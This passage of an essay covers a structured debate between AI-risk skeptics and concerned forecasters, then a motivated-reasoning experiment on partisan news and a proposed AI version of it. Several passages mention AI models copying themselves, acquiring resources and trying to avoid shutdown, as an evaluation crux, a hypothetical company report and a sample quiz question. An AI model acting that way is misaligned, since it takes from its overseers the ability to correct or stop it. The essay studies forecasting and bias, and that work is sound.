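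At least half of the concerned participants had a crux about this good on the list. At least half of the skeptics had one worth nearly 10% of an oracle, although an oracle is worth much less to people who are already almost sure of the answer. But the questions that mattered most to one group generally mattered little to the other, so answering them wouldn't necessarily reduce the disagreement.

The most promising question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The researchers ranked every possible pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, and used the middle pair as their example. The skeptic, whom they call Blake, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and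 the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%.

If evaluators find these abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so they will disagree more than before. If evaluators don't find them, Yael will come down to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. The expected gap is therefore

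0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than the original 22.7. On the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the question was expected to close about 5% of the disagreement.

So even one of the best cruxes that 22 people could find in two months would leave nearly all the disagreement unresolved. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a single question could settle most of it, the two sides would probably disagree less already. They also didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together, which might have a much larger effect.

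Still, the skeptics named evidence that would raise their estimates. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the three abilities, and to 1.3% after two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger than the first. People who refused to consider any evidence would not say they would raise their estimates tenfold. But the skeptics thought both events very unlikely, so they expected to make these changes only rarely.

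It isn't clear how far to trust such promises from either side. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a nearly identical one. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because politicians and the public were paying attention. Joe Carlsmith described making a similar mistake when he failed to predict how he would react to something he could easily foresee.

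### Whose change of mind counts

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers said their own estimates had halved, and would otherwise raise it to about 32%. The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, asked again in 2030, gave extinction from AI at least a 5% chance.

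Neither group cared nearly as much about the other group's authorities. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said it wouldn't affect their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though an accuser could call this pattern tribal loyalty. If people whose judgment you trust become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too, but you can't infer much from a new conclusion reached by someone you think reasons badly.

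The question about alignment researchers was also a poor test of whether skeptics listen to them, because it covered only the case where those researchers became less worried. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% learns little when an expert's estimate falls from 20% to 10%. A fairer question would be how skeptics would respond if several alignment researchers with low estimates became much more worried.

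### A crux about famous mathematical problems

One of the project's questions was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving any of a group of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems and the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. According to Dwarkesh Patel, AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in the autumn of 2026. Under the project's rules, this counts only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers finds that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

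The median skeptic had given such a result a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. If the result counts, it favors the skeptics' forecast by 2 to 1, which would be some evidence against the view that skeptics doubt the danger because they underrate the technology. But this is only one question, and both groups thought a solution unlikely.

In 2023, participants had also said how such a result would affect their estimates of the risk. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved one of the problems and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned participants' median was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. Neither group expected the news to make it much more worried. So if these skeptics keep their low estimates despite AI's progress in mathematics, they will be doing what they said they would do, though they may be wrong to think that mathematical ability has so little to do with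 danger.

Many of the other questions can't have a final answer yet. For example, one depends on average economic growth from 2023 to 2030, and another on a poll at the start of 2030. Once the answers are known, the institute would also need to ask the same people for new estimates to find out whether they respond to evidence as they said they would.

### The same dangers, centuries apart

The two groups agreed more about the distant future than you would expect from their headline numbers. Both estimated the chance that "powerful AI", which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work, would exist by 2100. The median estimate was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would do severe harm over the next thousand years, by causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable.

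| When the harm happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that capable robots would take longer to develop than capable software, and that society might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely.

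People who give AI a 30% chance of doing terrible harm do not seem unwilling to consider the danger. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." An accuser could answer that expecting the harm only after everyone alive today has died is a comfortable way to avoid facing it. That is possible, but someone with no wish to avoid the danger might give the same reasons for expecting a delay, and nobody today can check a forecast for 2450.

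The agreement also depends on counting many kinds of harm together. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%, a factor of 600 apart. The two groups still disagreed when the question was about the death of more than 60% of humanity, with medians of 32% and 1%.

### Two ways to multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues also suspected that the groups disagreed about something more basic than AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments and to what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but skeptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands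 of years, while concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

A concerned participant whom the researchers call Teshi described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If a skeptic thinks extinction requires five failures, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If a concerned person thinks survival requires three successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Both multiply correctly, and each individual probability sounds moderate. They disagree about what happens if nobody does anything special, and it's hard to think of an event before 2030 that would settle that.

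The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the groups understood each other. It comes mainly from the researchers' reading of the discussions, and participants could have adopted these general principles because they led to the conclusion they wanted. A better test would ask them to judge theoretical arguments about something unrelated to AI, where they have no preferred conclusion. The institute suggests studying this, along with the possible influence of personality. A later version of the research, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis.

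### Why staying apart doesn't prove motivated reasoning

The 22 participants spent two months on the subject, mostly understood each other and still disagreed. People who want only the truth can respond differently to the same evidence if they started with different beliefs or trust different sources. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separates both reasons from motivated reasoning. The disagreement alone therefore doesn't show that either side was unwilling to be persuaded.

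Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned person puts it at 25%. Both then learn something that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Each should multiply their odds by three, which takes the skeptic to 0.3% and the concerned person to 50%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 50. To the concerned person, the skeptic seems to have hardly reacted, even though both responded correctly to the evidence.

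People who differ in how much they trust a source can disagree about whether its report is evidence at all. Suppose an AI company reports that its model tried to avoid being shut down. A reader who thinks the company would report this in 90% of cases if it were true, and in 10% if it weren't, should multiply their odds that it happened by nine. A reader who thinks the company would report it in 90% of cases either way, because frightening stories attract investors, should leave their odds unchanged. The second reader may be wrong about the company, but they aren't refusing to listen when they ignore a report they consider uninformative.

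People might distrust a company because they dislike what it reports, and their starting beliefs could also be the result of years of motivated reasoning. The adversarial collaboration therefore doesn't rule out motivated reasoning on either side. Honest disagreement and motivated reasoning both predict roughly what happened, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

A test for motivated reasoning needs evidence that everyone should respond to in the same way, whatever they already believe and whichever sources they trust. The economist Michael Thaler found a way to produce such evidence.

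### True News and Fake News

Thaler asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers, mostly on political subjects. One question gave the US rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants answered with their median guess, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

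They then received a message saying that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came at random from either True News, whose messages were always true, or Fake News, whose messages were always false. Participants weren't told which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

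Suppose someone guesses 50, and the message says that the answer is greater. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, which the person has just said has a 50% chance. Fake News would send it if the answer were below 50, which also has a 50% chance. If the two sources are equally likely at the start, the probability that the message came from True News is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 50%.

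The message "less than" gives the same result, so an unbiased person should trust both messages equally. But someone who wants to believe that crime rose under Obama may find "greater than" more believable.

The test works because the message compares the answer with each person's own median guess. If the message had said that the murder rate rose under Obama, someone already 80% sure of this should have given True News an 80% chance, and someone 20% sure should have given it 20%. That difference would look like bias even though both were reasoning correctly. When the message refers to each person's median, a Republican who guesses 60 and a Democrat who guesses 45 should both find it uninformative about which source sent it. Their feelings about real newspapers and television channels don't matter either, because both sources are invented and people know how each one works.

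Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed checks that they were paying attention and understood the task. The main analysis left out the 90 who liked both parties equally. The remaining 897 gave 7,902 ratings of messages on nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination.

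On average, participants thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be True News if it suited their party than if it didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States. Participants trusted messages about these questions less than political messages that suited their party, and more than political messages that didn't. A second experiment with new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

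Participants even trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics. Past motivated reasoning would explain this. If people have already shifted their beliefs toward what they want to be true, their guesses will tend to be wrong in that direction, and a false message will place the answer even further that way. Participants who could revise their guesses were also more likely to move away from the average guess than toward it, so messages containing no information drove people further apart.

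Motivated reasoning doesn't have to be blatant to matter, because even a 9-point difference could add up over many pieces of news. Suppose people trust welcome messages at 54.5% and unwelcome ones at 45.5%. They are treating an uninformative message as if it had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in the direction they prefer. If two people with opposite wishes distorted every piece of news about AI this much, the ratio between their odds would grow by a factor of about 1.4 each time. After 16 pieces of news, they could go from agreeing completely to giving probabilities of 0.1% and 25%. Real news also contains information, which might pull them back together, and nobody knows whether the distortion would be as large for AI.

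The experiment's weak point is that it depends on honest and careful median guesses. Someone who says 50 but thinks the answer is probably higher should trust a "greater than" message more. Thaler checked for this and found it unlikely to explain the results. The experiment also tests two assumptions together, that people reason from motives and that the researcher has guessed those motives correctly, though the guess is fairly safe for American party politics.

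### The same test for AI

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on skeptics and concerned people. What follows is a proposal for how to do it.

The organizers would recruit 100 people from each side and ask each person ten questions about AI. The answers should be published numbers that few participants know, so that the organizers could pay people for accuracy on the same day. One question might be, "In a published test, in how many of 1,000 attempts did this model try to avoid being shut down?" Another could be how many hours of human work a certain model could do at an 80% success rate. A few neutral questions, such as how much a data center's cooling equipment weighs, would show how participants treat messages when they don't care about the answer.

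Suppose a concerned participant guesses 40 attempts out of 1,000 and a skeptic guesses 5. Each then gets a message from either True News or Fake News that the real number is greater or less than their own guess, and estimates the chance that the message is true. If concerned participants average 55% for "greater than" and 46% for "less than", they are favoring alarming news by 9 points. Their higher guesses can't explain this gap, because each message compares the real number with the participant's own guess.

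It is harder to say in advance what each side wants to believe. Republicans presumably like evidence that crime rose under a Democratic president. People who fear an AI catastrophe would surely prefer not to have one, but they may also want to be right, or to show that their careers have been worthwhile. An accuser who thinks concerned people are attached to their warnings should predict that they will trust alarming messages more, while one who accuses skeptics of wishful thinking should predict that skeptics will trust reassuring messages more. As in the six-step repair, accusers have to state their predictions before seeing any results. The organizers could also ask participants, some weeks earlier, which answers they would be pleased to hear, and check whether those wishes predict trust better than which side the participants are on.

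One hundred people would be enough to detect an effect as large as Thaler's. If answers about AI vary about as much as answers about politics, 1,000 ratings from each side would give a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a 9-point difference would be easy to detect. The organizers could also tell whether one side was more biased than the other if the two effects differed by at least about 5 points. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration would be too few, since 11 people on each side answering ten questions each would give a standard error of about 5 points.

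If both sides equally favored messages they wanted to hear, neither could dismiss the other by accusing it of refusing to listen. If only one side did, its members would have good reason to check how they had judged earlier news about AI, though their opponents could still be wrong about the risk. If neither side showed an effect larger than 2 or 3 points, people should stop accusing opponents like these participants of not wanting to listen. They could still argue that the other side is mistaken.
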